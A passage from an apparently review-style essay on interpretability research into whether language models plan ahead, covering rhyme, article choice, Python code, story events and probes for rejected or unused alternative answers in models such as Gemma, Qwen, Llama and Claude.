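In a fairer test, Jacopin cut the prompt off at the line break and intervened there, so that the model had a whole line to write. With "around" added, Gemma 2 2B made it the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, "green" had come at the end of the line, with suitable words leading up to it. The number of Gemma's lines that rhymed with "around" did rise, from 21 to 38. But when Jacopin left out lines that ended on "around" itself, the numbers were 17 and 23, a difference that chance could easily produce.

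How the researchers selected features might explain this contrast. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a rhyme that the model had written. Jacopin had no such tool for the small models and selected features by the words they promote. A feature that mostly makes the model write a particular word next will do so at a line break, and its failure to work as a plan doesn't show that the model has no plan.

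Jacopin therefore ran a test that needs no features, using pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the last word. Jacopin replaced Gemma 2 2B's whole activation at the line break, in every layer, with the one from the other poem. Of the 1,260 lines the model then wrote, only 11 took on the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. The test could have detected an effect in as few as 1.4% of lines. The activations at the two line breaks differed, so they contained some trace of the preceding word, but this trace did not determine the rhyme.

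This result is limited to one model, which rhymed correctly in only 28% of these poems. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely in this format to be worth testing. But the result agrees with Ma and Rui's patching experiments, in which the line break had little or no effect in any of the smaller models. The lack of a usable plan at the line break in small models is therefore not just an artifact of feature selection.

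Jacopin considers improvisation the simplest explanation but acknowledges that this is an inference. However, the patch changed only the activation at the line break. The first rhyme word kept its original activation, so the model could still attend to it at any point in the line.

### Looking back or storing a plan

The couplet about the captain shows what the possibilities would look like. The first line ends in "bay", and the model writes "Watching the last ship sail away". It might look back at "bay" only when it needs the last word. It might look back repeatedly and favour words that can lead to an "-ay" rhyme. Or it might store a rhyme at the line break and use it from there. Each would respond differently to a change in the model's activations:

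| How the model finds its rhyme | Change at the line break | Change at "bay" | Words before the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks back at "bay" only at the end | No effect | New rhyme | Stay the same |
| Looks back at "bay" throughout the line | No effect | New rhyme | Change with the rhyme |
| Stores a rhyme at the line break | New rhyme | New rhyme, but only in earlier layers | Change with the rhyme |

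For most open models, changes at the line break do little, which rules out the last row. To choose between the other two, we need to know what happened to the words before the rhyme. Ma and Rui write that these models rely on the first rhyme word throughout generation, but they measured only how patching affected the ending, and that result fits the first row just as well. Maar and colleagues give better evidence that models look back throughout, since they found that steering at the first rhyme word changed the rest of the line in a helpful way.

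Gemma 3 27B fits the last row best. Both teams could change its rhyme at the line break, and Maar and colleagues found that steering there affected the intermediate words similarly to steering at the first rhyme word. They suggest that some information also travels directly from the first rhyme word to later tokens, which would explain why interventions at the line break are somewhat less effective.

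Looking back throughout the line can count as planning in the sense that a later requirement shapes earlier words, but the model need not have chosen a rhyme word in advance. At "Watching the last ship", it could favour words that could lead to some "-ay" ending, and pick "away" only after "sail". A writer who knows that a line must rhyme with "bay" but hasn't yet thought of a rhyme is in a similar position.

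An effect from replacing the activation at the first rhyme word is, on its own, weak evidence of planning. In the earliest layers, the activation at "fright" contains little more than the word itself. Replacing it with the activation for "fear" is almost the same as editing the prompt, and any model that can rhyme should respond to that, whether or not it plans.

### What explains the disagreement

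Some of the results differ because the models themselves differ. Ma and Rui used the same prompts and method on Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B, and only Gemma relied on the line break. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B, and Maar and colleagues could steer the much smaller Gemma 2 9B at the line break. Tokenization doesn't explain the difference either. Gemma 3 treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while the other two models combine them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models also separate them and don't rely on the line break. The cause may be training or details of the architecture, but Ma and Rui leave this open.

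Other differences come from the methods. Jacopin's original test started the model one word from the end, while the Claude tests left it a whole line to write. The choice of feature can also have a large effect. In one small Qwen model, swapping one added feature for another changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to almost 34,000-fold, though even the larger increase brought it to only 0.9%. The best steering strength varied from 1 to 25 between setups, and Lindsey and colleagues gave no numerical strength for their position test. This variation makes it hard to interpret a single failed feature test or to compare a single successful one with others.

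Whether an intervention changes the rhyme can depend on where it is applied. In the April paper, Jacopin reported that six other methods had failed to change rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, including steering with average differences between rhyme groups. Maar and colleagues used the same general approach successfully on 23 models, but they applied it at the end of the first line, while Jacopin applied it just before the missing word. The July revision therefore limits the claim to the methods tested.

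The experiments on Claude and on the small open models used different methods as well as different models, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference in results. None of these studies replaced whole activations in Claude at the line break and at the first rhyme word, as Ma and Rui did in open models. It is therefore uncertain whether Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses information from the first rhyme word when the line break has no features for candidate words, as was the case in about half of the poems.

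The remaining disagreement comes from different definitions of planning. Maar and colleagues report implicit planning in models with as few as one billion parameters, although they find it weaker there. Jacopin thinks that models of about this size probably choose the rhyme only when they have to write it. Both conclusions can be true, because Maar's team tests whether the coming rhyme affects the words before it, while Jacopin tests whether the line break holds a plan for the rhyme. A small model could be influenced by the sound of "bay" throughout the line and still not choose "away" until the last word.

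## Does planning appear in tasks other than poetry?

Many lines can lead up to the same rhyme, so it is hard to tell which words in a line the rhyme has influenced. Planning is easier to test with grammar. For example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word, so a model that reliably writes "an" in the right places needs some information about a word it hasn't written yet.

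### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models 458 unfinished sentences describing a profession or an object, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Only 105 called for "an", and "a" is also much more common in English.

All five models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, wrote "a" in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it. The two smallest never wrote "an", the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes did, and the largest wrote it in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it.

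To see how the models chose, the researchers traced feature circuits, diagrams like the attribution graphs for Claude. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is". They activate features that promote words beginning with "acc", which in turn activate features that promote "an". More of the influence in a model's circuit tended to pass through features for the coming noun when the model got "an" right than when it got it wrong.

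The researchers then changed the noun features in sentences that needed "an". Where a model had chosen correctly, setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. Where it had chosen wrongly, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help, so the improvement was specific to the noun features. Changing the noun features had little effect in sentences that needed "a". A model seems to write "a" by default and to use the noun mainly to switch to "an", so a correct "a" is hardly any evidence of planning.

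A feature for "accountant" might also promote "an" directly, because the two often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features so that the noun features could no longer act through them. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the noun features now hurt as often as it helped. In another test, they boosted the same features in unrelated children's stories. The noun often appeared, but seldom with "a" or "an" in front of it, so boosting a noun's feature doesn't automatically produce its article too.

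Another explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen address this with a second task, in which "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue "is 1". A model is much less likely to have stored "is 1" as a unit. The 8B and 14B models always chose "is" correctly, and boosting the features for the number again helped models that had failed. This doesn't rule out the explanation for nouns, but it shows that the mechanism doesn't depend on familiar phrases.

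### What the smaller models lack

The smaller models could work out the right noun or number, but they failed to use it when choosing the article or verb before it. Given the right article, even the smallest models named the expected noun more than 60% of the time. On the counting task, they gave the right number even after the wrong verb, which produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

The two smallest models had few noun features active at "is". The 4B and 8B models had many when they correctly produced "an" and far fewer when they failed to. Boosting these features corrected many of their errors, so these models already had the link from noun to article, but the noun features were often too weak to trigger it. Hanna and Ameisen call these circuits "nascent". The 14B model had many noun features active even when it made a mistake, so its remaining errors probably have another cause.

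In the larger models, the verb also influenced the number. When the researchers forced "is" where "are" was correct, the 14B and 32B models often then wrote "1". When the verb and number agree, the model may therefore have chosen the verb first and then a number to match.

The ability also depends on the language. In Spanish, the article before a noun depends on the noun's gender. No model produced the feminine "la" in more than about 60% of the cases that needed it, and interventions had little effect, mainly because few noun features were active. Chinese requires a measure word before many nouns, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". The researchers took ten Chinese sentences and replaced the noun features in one with those from another. The measure word for the substituted noun then appeared in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. Qwen models are much stronger in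 Chinese than in Spanish, which may explain the difference.

### From the next phrase to a whole line

The same models did much worse over longer distances. The 14B model completed couplets with a correct rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for another rhyme, the 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets. But the new second lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original ones did. When the researchers removed the last word of each second line and kept steering, the models supplied the new rhyme about equally often after the original and new lines.

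The circuits may explain this. Near the end of the second line, features that signal an approaching line ending cause the model to attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Boosting these features early in the line made models rhyme too soon, by more than two tokens. This mostly matches the late look-back in the captain example.

Maar and colleagues did find an effect on the words in between, in Qwen3 models as well as others. The difference in results may come from the tests. Maar's team removed the first line before asking the model for the missing word. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, so the model could find the new rhyme regardless of the words in the second line, and their test could easily have missed a weak effect on those words.

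A few of the larger models' circuits contained features for a word that the model would write a few words later. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted this feature in a children's story, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". They repeated this with other words and counted how often the word appeared in text that made sense, with the preceding words adapted to fit it. Even the 14B model did this only about 10% of the time. Preparing a phrase of three or four words may be an early stage of longer planning, but these models do it unreliably.

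### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested articles in another way, in the same 23 models they had used for rhymes. They wrote questions that each suggested one of two nouns, such as "elephant" or "whale", without naming it. They then steered the models from one noun to the other as in the rhyme experiments, using the difference in average activations between 13 questions about one noun and 13 about the other.

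In all 23 models, steering from a noun like "elephant" to one like "whale" made "a" more common in the answers and "an" less common, and steering the other way did the reverse. Because the article comes before the noun, this looks like evidence that the intended answer affects the words before it.

Steering changed the nouns themselves less reliably. When a question strongly suggested "elephant", steering toward "whale" produced that word only a fraction as often as a question about whales did. The researchers suggest that information about the answer is spread over several positions and layers, so changing a single position or layer isn't enough. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?".

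Steering could have changed the article directly rather than through the noun. Questions about elephants lead to the word "an" as well as to "elephant", so the average difference between the two sets of questions may contain the article itself. The researchers counted how often "a" and "an" appeared, which doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

In a smaller experiment, Maar and colleagues found evidence of planning when Gemma 3 27B answered simple arithmetic questions. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", with an answer beginning "Now there". The model normally continues "are 3". When the researchers steered it towards questions whose answer was 1, it wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they inserted "is" without steering, the model never continued with "1", so the steering must have carried information about the number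 as well as the verb. This control matters because inserting "is" often did lead to "1" in the larger Qwen3 models.

The effect was much weaker across all the test questions. Steering from 3 to 1 changed the verb in 9.4% of cases and the number in 9%. Steering from 1 to 3 changed the verb in 53% of cases but never changed the number. There were only ten test questions for each answer, so the question about keys probably accounts for most of the success from 3 to 1. The experiment is good evidence that such planning can happen in this model, but not that it usually does.

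Maar and colleagues also found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little to answering questions. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets. These models don't seem to use a single planning mechanism for every task.

### Planning in computer code

In code, an early choice can determine whether a program works, and the word that explains it may come several tokens later. Nainani and colleagues searched for planning in Gemma 2 2B while it wrote short Python programs. The model has 26 layers with about 16,000 dictionary features each, so a text of 100 tokens gives more than 40 million combinations of feature and position to test. They narrowed these down in five steps:

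1. For the next token, find a small set of features that is enough to recover at least 60% of the model's original prediction. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
2. Keep only features that promote a token the model goes on to write later. Group those at the same layer and position that promote the same token, which gives about 50 per group.
3. Suppress a whole group and let the model write on. The group is a candidate for planning if this has the three effects in their definition, including the loss of the later token.
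4. Work backwards through the text to find the earliest position where the features have this effect.
5. Test the remaining features just before the later token. If they matter only there, the model was improvising that token.

The first test of the procedure used the carrot couplet. The instruction-tuned version of the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". It had found a good rhyme without planning it, since no features met the criteria for planning. Features for speech sounds and for compulsion (as in "had to grab") combined to produce "habit", and the features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step.

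They then applied the procedure to 60 programming tasks that this model solves. It found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and gave the other 36 neither label. So correct code, like a correct rhyme, does not prove that the model planned.

In one planning case, the model had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. It began with "digits.sort()", which puts the digits in order. Features for "sort" were active before it wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed them, the model began with "max_num = 0" instead, never sorted the list and failed the task.

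Nainani and colleagues left other cases, labelled "can't say", out of their counts. In one, suppressing features for "for" changed the program in the required way, but "for" was already in the prompt. In another, suppressing features for a minus sign made the model write rows of quotation marks.

The base model, which has had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It often still planned, but for the wrong token. In one task, the correct formula was *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. The base model had features for the "2" in that formula, but also for a minus sign from an incorrect formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice of target but doesn't create the ability to plan. These examples fit that conclusion, although the planning tasks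 may just have been harder.

The same task shows a weakness in the method. The prompt asks the model to "find the nth tetrahedral number", and the procedure places the earliest planning for "2" in the first layer at the word "find". A model can't use words that come later in the prompt, so at "find" it had no information about what to find. A feature there can't be a plan for this formula, even though it meets both criteria. Suppressing it may just have disturbed everything that followed. Features at later positions may still contain a plan, but the researchers report no test with random features to show how often a disturbance alone would be mistaken for a plan. The "sort" case is more convincing because its earliest feature is in layer 17, at a position after the full task description.

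### Repeat or switch

A model can also settle on a strategy without preparing any words for it. In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw a series of past choices between A and B, ending with A. The prompt said the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad. It told the model to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice, and to answer with a single letter.

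The Jacobian lens showed words such as "repeat" and "continuation" at the final full stop of the happy version, and "switch" and "change" at the final full stop of the sad version. The prompt named both strategies, so if the lens were only picking up words from the prompt, it should have shown both strategies in each version. The researchers then removed the directions for one strategy and added those for the other. This changed the answer from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad version.

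The paper calls this a "plan swap", and in everyday language "switch" would be a very simple plan. It isn't a plan under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because the model writes the letter first, so there are no earlier words for the strategy to shape.

The experiment closely resembles another in the same paper, in which the unspoken word is clearly a step in a calculation rather than a plan. The prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and replacing the unspoken "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, replacing the intermediate word produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5.

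The one real difference is that "switch" describes something the model is about to do, while "spider" is a fact about the question. The swap therefore shows internal information guiding a choice, which is one of the three claims Sion separates. But Sion also points out that readable options in general may reflect either a stored relation or a calculation made on the spot. Here the model may associate a bad outcome with switching, without considering what either choice would lead to. Ordinary multi-step inference explains the result well enough. If the model had to justify its choice in a sentence before giving the letter, researchers could check whether the swap changed the sentence too.

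### Longer sentences and stories

Researchers have rarely tested for planning in long, free-form answers. Hanna and Ameisen's animal stories show one reason why. A typical continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", but "small, curious" would suit many other animals. If the words before the target word would fit almost anything, planning the target would have little effect on them.

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of a given length ending in a given word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". The model almost always got the length exactly right for sentences of up to ten words. For 24-word sentences, the median error was less than four words.

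The model stores the requested sentence length at the token "-word" in "10-word". Replacing the activation there with one from a request for a shorter sentence made the model more likely to write "telescope" early. Three attention heads in layer 18 read this information, and their combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches. The model uses the same heads when it must infer a length from earlier examples, such as in lists of DNA sequences.

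This is good evidence that a model keeps track of an ending many words ahead, but it concerns the sentence's length, not its last word, which the prompt supplies. It also can't show whether the length affects the earlier words, because Dunefsky and colleagues used only pairs of requests for which the model's two sentences were identical until the shorter one was about to end.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, studied much longer texts. They asked four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters to "write a long story", 500 times each. Another language model picked out the main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each by whether it changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of each event, probes predicted the labels of later events. For at least the next four events, the probes did better than a baseline that used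 only how common each label was.

The team also trained predictors on a separate model's numerical summaries of the story text so far. Most earlier decoding studies lacked such a comparison. The probes clearly beat these text-only predictors for the next event, but not for any event after it. The study therefore gives no good evidence that the models' activations reveal more about those later events than the text does.

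Jung and colleagues also tried steering the stories. In OLMo 3.1 32B, adding a direction for relationship events led to more of them, and subtracting it led to fewer, but only at high strengths and with some loss of quality. The same method didn't work on Gemma 4 31B. The OLMo result isn't evidence of planning, because the team steered at every token and so could influence each event as the model was writing it.

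### Distance, constraint and size

The evidence is best where the target is close and only one form of the preceding word is correct:

| Task | Distance to the target | Constraint on the words before it | Models | Does the target shape those words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article before a noun | Second word ahead | Only one form is correct | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Reliably at 14B, sometimes at 4B and 8B |
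| Python programs | Two tokens to a line of code | The program has to work | Gemma 2 2B | In 13 of 60 tasks, by a fairly loose test |
| Rhyming couplets | Up to a whole line | Many wordings fit | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | No clear sign in most couplets |
| Sentence of a set length | Up to 24 words | Many wordings fit | Llama 3.1 70B | Not tested |
| Long stories | One or more events | Almost none | Four models, 24B to 32B | Not tested |

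Distance and constraint change together in these tasks, so it isn't clear which one makes planning harder to find. Planning over a short distance is also easier to study, because researchers can clearly judge a single word as right or wrong.

The effect of size is clearest within the Qwen3 family, where training and architecture are similar. Maar and colleagues report planning in models with only one billion parameters, while Qwen3 1.7B never wrote "an", but the two studies measured different things. Maar and colleagues measured how models respond when steering artificially strengthens an answer, whereas the article task first measured what models do unaided. Boosting the noun features also corrected many of the smaller Qwen3 models' mistakes, so a small model may have the connections for planning but rarely use them. Size also doesn't guarantee long-range planning, since Ma and Rui found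 that Llama 3 70B made almost no use of the line break when rhyming.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan case by case, wherever planning reduces their errors enough to justify the capacity it uses. In ordinary training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives "an" from the training text before it has to predict "accountant", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output removes this correction, which is another reason it may encourage planning.

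## Do models represent answers that they do not give?

If a model chose its plan from several options, the rejected ones may have left traces in its activations. These traces are harder to find than a representation of a word that the model goes on to write. Researchers can see that word in the output and check whether an intervention removes it. For an answer the model never gives, they have to decide what it might have been. If they take the options from the prompt, a probe may only detect that the model has read them. If they suppress an unused option, the answer may well stay the same whether or not the model had represented that option.

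Asking the model afterwards doesn't show whether it had already chosen an answer either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives an example in which a user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number, and the model answers "7". If the user repeated the conversation word for word, the activations would be the same, because they depend only on the text. If the model then answered "3", the difference could only come from the random selection of the final token. The first answer therefore doesn't show that the model had chosen 7 before the question.

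### Three ways to have an alternative

Suppose a user asks whether to take the train or the plane, and the model answers "train". The word "plane" could have been present inside the model in three senses.

The model may have given "train" a probability of 70% and "plane" 30%. Language models produce a spread of probabilities like this at every token, so in this sense they always represent answers that they don't give.

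The model may also have had several candidates active at once, meaning that its activations contained both "train" and "plane" in a form that later layers could use. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had two rhyme words active, "rabbit" and "habit".

To compare the consequences of different answers, a model would also have to carry information about those consequences in its activations, such as the arrival times, and this information would have to influence its choice. In the couplet about the captain, the model could produce "away" rather than "grey" without any such comparison.

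Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether a model's activations can be used to predict how likely it is to reach each possible final answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote solutions to multiple-choice maths problems. At each token of a solution, the researchers sampled many alternative continuations to estimate the probability of each final answer. They then trained a linear probe to predict these probabilities from the activation at that token. The probe's error was 0.11, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. A probe that used activations from a different model, Gemma 2 2B, given the same text, had an error of 0.19, and always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85.

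The comparison suggests that Llama's activations contain some information about its own possible answers that is harder to get from the text. But Gemma 2 2B is also a smaller model, so it may summarise the text less well. The test covered only ten problems, and the probes were trained and tested on tokens from the same solutions, where neighbouring tokens often have similar probabilities. Even a perfect prediction of how likely each answer was would not show that the model held the answers as separate candidates.

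### Unused routes that were also correct

*Internal Planning in Language Models* looked for alternative answers active inside models during a task where the researchers knew every correct answer. They trained their own models, using the design of the smallest GPT-3 model with a newer method of encoding token positions. They trained some to predict only the next token and others to predict several tokens ahead.

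In the main task, the prompt lists the connections in a small network, and the model writes a route from point 1 to point 2. If the connections are 1–9, 7–2, 9–5, 1–3, 3–7 and 5–2, then 1–9–5–2 and 1–3–7–2 are both correct. The actual networks also contained decoy routes of the same length, which started at 1 but never reached 2. The researchers renumbered the points at random in each network, so a model couldn't learn that 9 is usually a good step.

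A separate network compressed the model's activations over the whole prompt, often more than half a million numbers, into one of 256 codes. The researchers made similar codes for the model's final-layer activations at later tokens. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of examples in which codes $a$ and $b$ occur together. If the codes are unrelated, every fraction is 1 and the sum is 0.

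The researchers first used this to measure how far ahead the models prepare. For text from an artificial grammar, where each token depends mostly on its neighbours, the mutual information ten tokens ahead was about a fifth of its value for the next token. It didn't fall this way in the path-finding task. For short routes, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

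One test for unused answers used the networks that a model had solved correctly. It measured the mutual information between the prompt's code and the correct route that the model had not written, then divided it by the mutual information between the code and a decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the code contains more information about the unused correct route than about the decoy.

| Route length | Model trained to predict | Unused correct route ÷ decoy | Networks solved |
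|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 points | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 points | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 points | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

The decoys are also in the prompt, so merely echoing the prompt wouldn't favour the unused correct route over them. The models therefore preserve information about correct answers they don't give. The drop for longer routes is harder to interpret because the ratios aren't strictly comparable. The researchers used one code for each whole short route, but averaged the results for individual points on long routes.

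This information needn't mean that the model worked out two complete routes. Training accepted any shortest route as the answer, so a model that predicts well should divide its probability between the two correct first steps, and the information may reflect only that division. The correct routes are also the only ones connected to point 2. A model that works backwards has to find the points next to the goal, and these belong to both routes. The codes give only averages over many networks, and the researchers did not intervene to test whether the model used the information it had preserved.

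### A route that the model rejected

Sion studied alternatives that were worse than the model's choice. Each prompt described a small graph with two first moves, A and B. Each move led to a separate branch of states with arbitrary labels, and the branches ended in different rewards. The model had to name the better move with a single letter.

Sion tried four models. Three of them, including two with about 32 billion parameters, chose correctly in only 55% to 61% of short graphs. The fourth, Gemma-4-31B-it, a Google model tuned to follow instructions, got all 60 short test graphs right, and 48 of 60 with branches four steps long. Sion used this model for the experiments.

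The original plan was to decode the last state on the rejected branch. But in all 300 pilot graphs, this state had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program could have found it without following any route. Sion chose the second state on the rejected branch instead. The probe had to pick it out from six candidates, using the activation at the last token before the model's answer.

Sion tested the probe on pairs of related graphs with different rejected branches but the same best move. The probe had to be right on both graphs, which independent random guesses would achieve in 1 of 36 pairs, or 0.028. Sion preregistered the probe, the baselines and the criterion for success. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, scored 0.195.

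In follow-up experiments, Sion found that the probe couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen move. The probe represented each candidate by the embeddings of its label, which contain no information about the label's place in the graph. When Sion replaced these with activations from the point where the model read each label, the score rose to about 0.69.

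This success may come from elimination. In these graphs, only two states are two steps from the start, one on each branch, and the control that picked the one not on the chosen branch scored 0.818. Decoding accuracy in this task therefore can't show whether the activations contain anything specific to the rejected branch, no matter how many graphs researchers test.

### Two worlds with the same clues

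Sion redesigned the graphs to prevent elimination. Each branch split into two continuations of equal length, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Between the two graphs, or "worlds", in each pair, the reward and dead end on the rejected branch swapped places, while the best move, the chosen route and the set of labels stayed the same. The probe had to identify which rejected continuation led to the reward.

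In the most important version, the labels the probe used came before the point where the two prompts first differed. A transformer's activations can't depend on later text, so the activations at these labels should be identical in both worlds. Sion confirmed this in 1,000 pairs.

It follows that no decoder can succeed with these clues alone. Call the two continuations $u$ and $v$, and suppose that $u$ is correct in the first world and $v$ in the second. Let $D$ stand for everything the decoder receives, which is the model's choice, the two candidates and the activations at their labels. $D$ is the same in both worlds, so a decoder $g$ must give the same answer, $g(D)$, in both. Since $u$ and $v$ are different, this answer can be right in at most one of them:

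$$\mathbf{1}[g(D)=u]+\mathbf{1}[g(D)=v]\le 1$$

Each term is 1 if the decoder is right in that world and 0 if it is wrong. The decoder's accuracy on the pair is half the sum of the terms, and it can't exceed 0.5. The same limit therefore applies to any collection of such pairs.

Guessing at random doesn't help. If the decoder answers $u$ with probability $p$ and $v$ with probability $q$, its expected accuracy is $(p+q)/2$, which is again at most 0.5 because $p+q$ can't exceed 1. This requires only that the random guesses don't depend on which world it is.

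Sion's probe also received the activation just before the model's answer, which comes after the changed text and can differ between the worlds. If the probe scored reliably above 0.5, it would have to be using information from this activation. That still wouldn't prove that the model had followed the rejected branch forwards, because the prompt contains all the rules of the graph, and the model might have worked backwards from the reward or processed the rules in some other way.

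Sion also corrected the statistical test before recording the model's activations. The original plan was to count a pair as a success if the probe was right in both worlds, and to treat 0.25 as chance. But a probe could detect that the worlds differ, and so give opposite answers, without detecting which answer belongs to which world. It would then be right in both worlds half the time, for a score of 0.5. In simulations of such probes, the planned test gave a false positive every time. Sion therefore switched to accuracy on individual worlds, where these probes score 0.5, which is chance for that measure.

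| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch | 0.886 | 0.083 |
| Continuation of the chosen branch | 0.756 | 0.5 |
| Continuation of the rejected branch, labels before the change | 0.521 | 0.5 |
| Continuation of the rejected branch, labels after the change | 0.703 | 0.5 |

The key accuracy was 0.521, which is not clearly different from chance (p = 0.18). Accuracy rose to 0.703 when the changed rules came before the labels, which allowed the activations at the labels to differ between worlds. A decoder that used only these activations scored 0.445, and the best control scored 0.517, so the probe seems to have needed both the activations at the labels and the one before the answer. Perhaps the model records, when it reads the label, whether a continuation leads to the reward, but doesn't copy this to the last token. Sion treats all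 the results from the redesigned graphs as exploratory, and the controls may not have suited this version as well as the probe did.

### Why a failed probe does not show absence

Sion's first probe could hardly read labels, so it would have failed even if the model had represented the rejected branch in detail. The first run with the redesigned graphs had a similar problem. Accuracy for the rejected branch was 0.479, but the probe also identified the first state on the chosen branch only 40% of the time, and Sion had required 80%. Sion therefore called the result inconclusive, collected more data and chose a better layer before running the test that gave 0.521.

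That later failure is more informative, because the same kind of probe could now read the chosen branch. But information about the rejected branch might be at another token, in another layer or in a form this probe can't detect. A real effect might also be very small. Sion estimated that if the true accuracy were about 0.52, a further test with 600 families of graphs would have only about a 35% chance of detecting the effect, and decided not to run it.

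The model may also not have needed to keep the information that Sion was looking for. Choosing the better move depends on the reward each branch leads to, not the label of a state along the way. The paired worlds swapped the labels on the rejected branch but left its reward unchanged, so this probe would have found nothing even if Gemma had carefully compared the two rewards.

Sion's results don't contradict those on unused correct routes. The path-finding study used small models trained on 16 million examples of each version of the task, and the alternative was a correct answer that training had also rewarded. Sion studied Gemma, a general-purpose model, and the alternative was a wrong answer whose details hardly mattered once the model had found the better move. The path-finding study also used activations from the whole prompt, while Sion looked for the missing information at the last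 token. The path-finding result is good evidence that a model can preserve information about an alternative when training favors doing so. We don't yet know whether general-purpose models also keep the details of options they reject.

### Two usable answers in one activation

Neither study tested whether the model could still have used the alternative. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simpler task in *From Parameters to Answers*. They gave the base model Qwen2.5-3B two country names, such as France and Germany, and asked for the capital of the first or the second. The prompt didn't mention Paris or Berlin. The model might retrieve only the capital it needs, or retrieve both and then select one.

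The researchers found a component of the activation at the end of the question that represented which country the prompt asked about. In layer 26, they switched this component to the other country, which shifted the model towards the other capital. They then made two copies of the altered activation in a slightly later layer, setting the component to "first" in one and "second" in the other and leaving everything else unchanged. A question passed only if each copy led to the corresponding capital and the changes had more effect than random changes of the same size.

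Depending on the layer, 24 to 28 of 40 questions passed in one test group and 32 to 34 of 44 in another. So for most questions, a single activation contained two capitals that the model could still use, even though it would normally have given only one.

Another experiment shows why both copies were necessary. When Wei and colleagues changed the activation at the word "first" or "second" in the earliest layer, the answer changed. But when they then reset the selection in layers 15 to 19, they recovered the original capital in at most 2 of 40 questions in one group and 1 of 44 in the other. The early change had probably altered which capital the model retrieved, so a changed answer alone doesn't show that the model had two answers available.

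The result is limited to one model and one type of question. Three instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families failed earlier stages of the test, although Gemma came close. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the limits of their linear method and don't conclude that these models never hold two answers. The prompt also named both countries, which could lead a model to look up both capitals. The rhyme words in Claude are better evidence that a model represents candidates it comes up with itself.

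Researchers disagree about whether several candidates can stay active over a longer stretch of reasoning. Some study models that reason by passing continuous lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of writing words. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports that the evidence in such models was spread over three or four lines of reasoning on average. In *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), only models that had learned to reason this way from scratch showed signs of several candidates. In models adapted from ordinary ones, the candidates collapsed or the model used a shortcut. Interventions may not settle the question. If removing an early step changes the answer, that step may have passed on an early commitment to one answer, or it may have been part of a continuing competition between several, as *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points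 out.

### Does the model compare where the options lead?

In a multiple-choice question, all the options are in the prompt, so if a model compares them, the comparison should be easy to find. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured how activations at different tokens vary together in 14 open models. In the middle layers, most of the variation followed a few shared patterns. In later layers, more distinct relations appeared between the question and the options, and among the options. The models' preferences for an answer also became clearest after the middle layers. Changing the representation of one option around the middle layers could shift which option the model later preferred.

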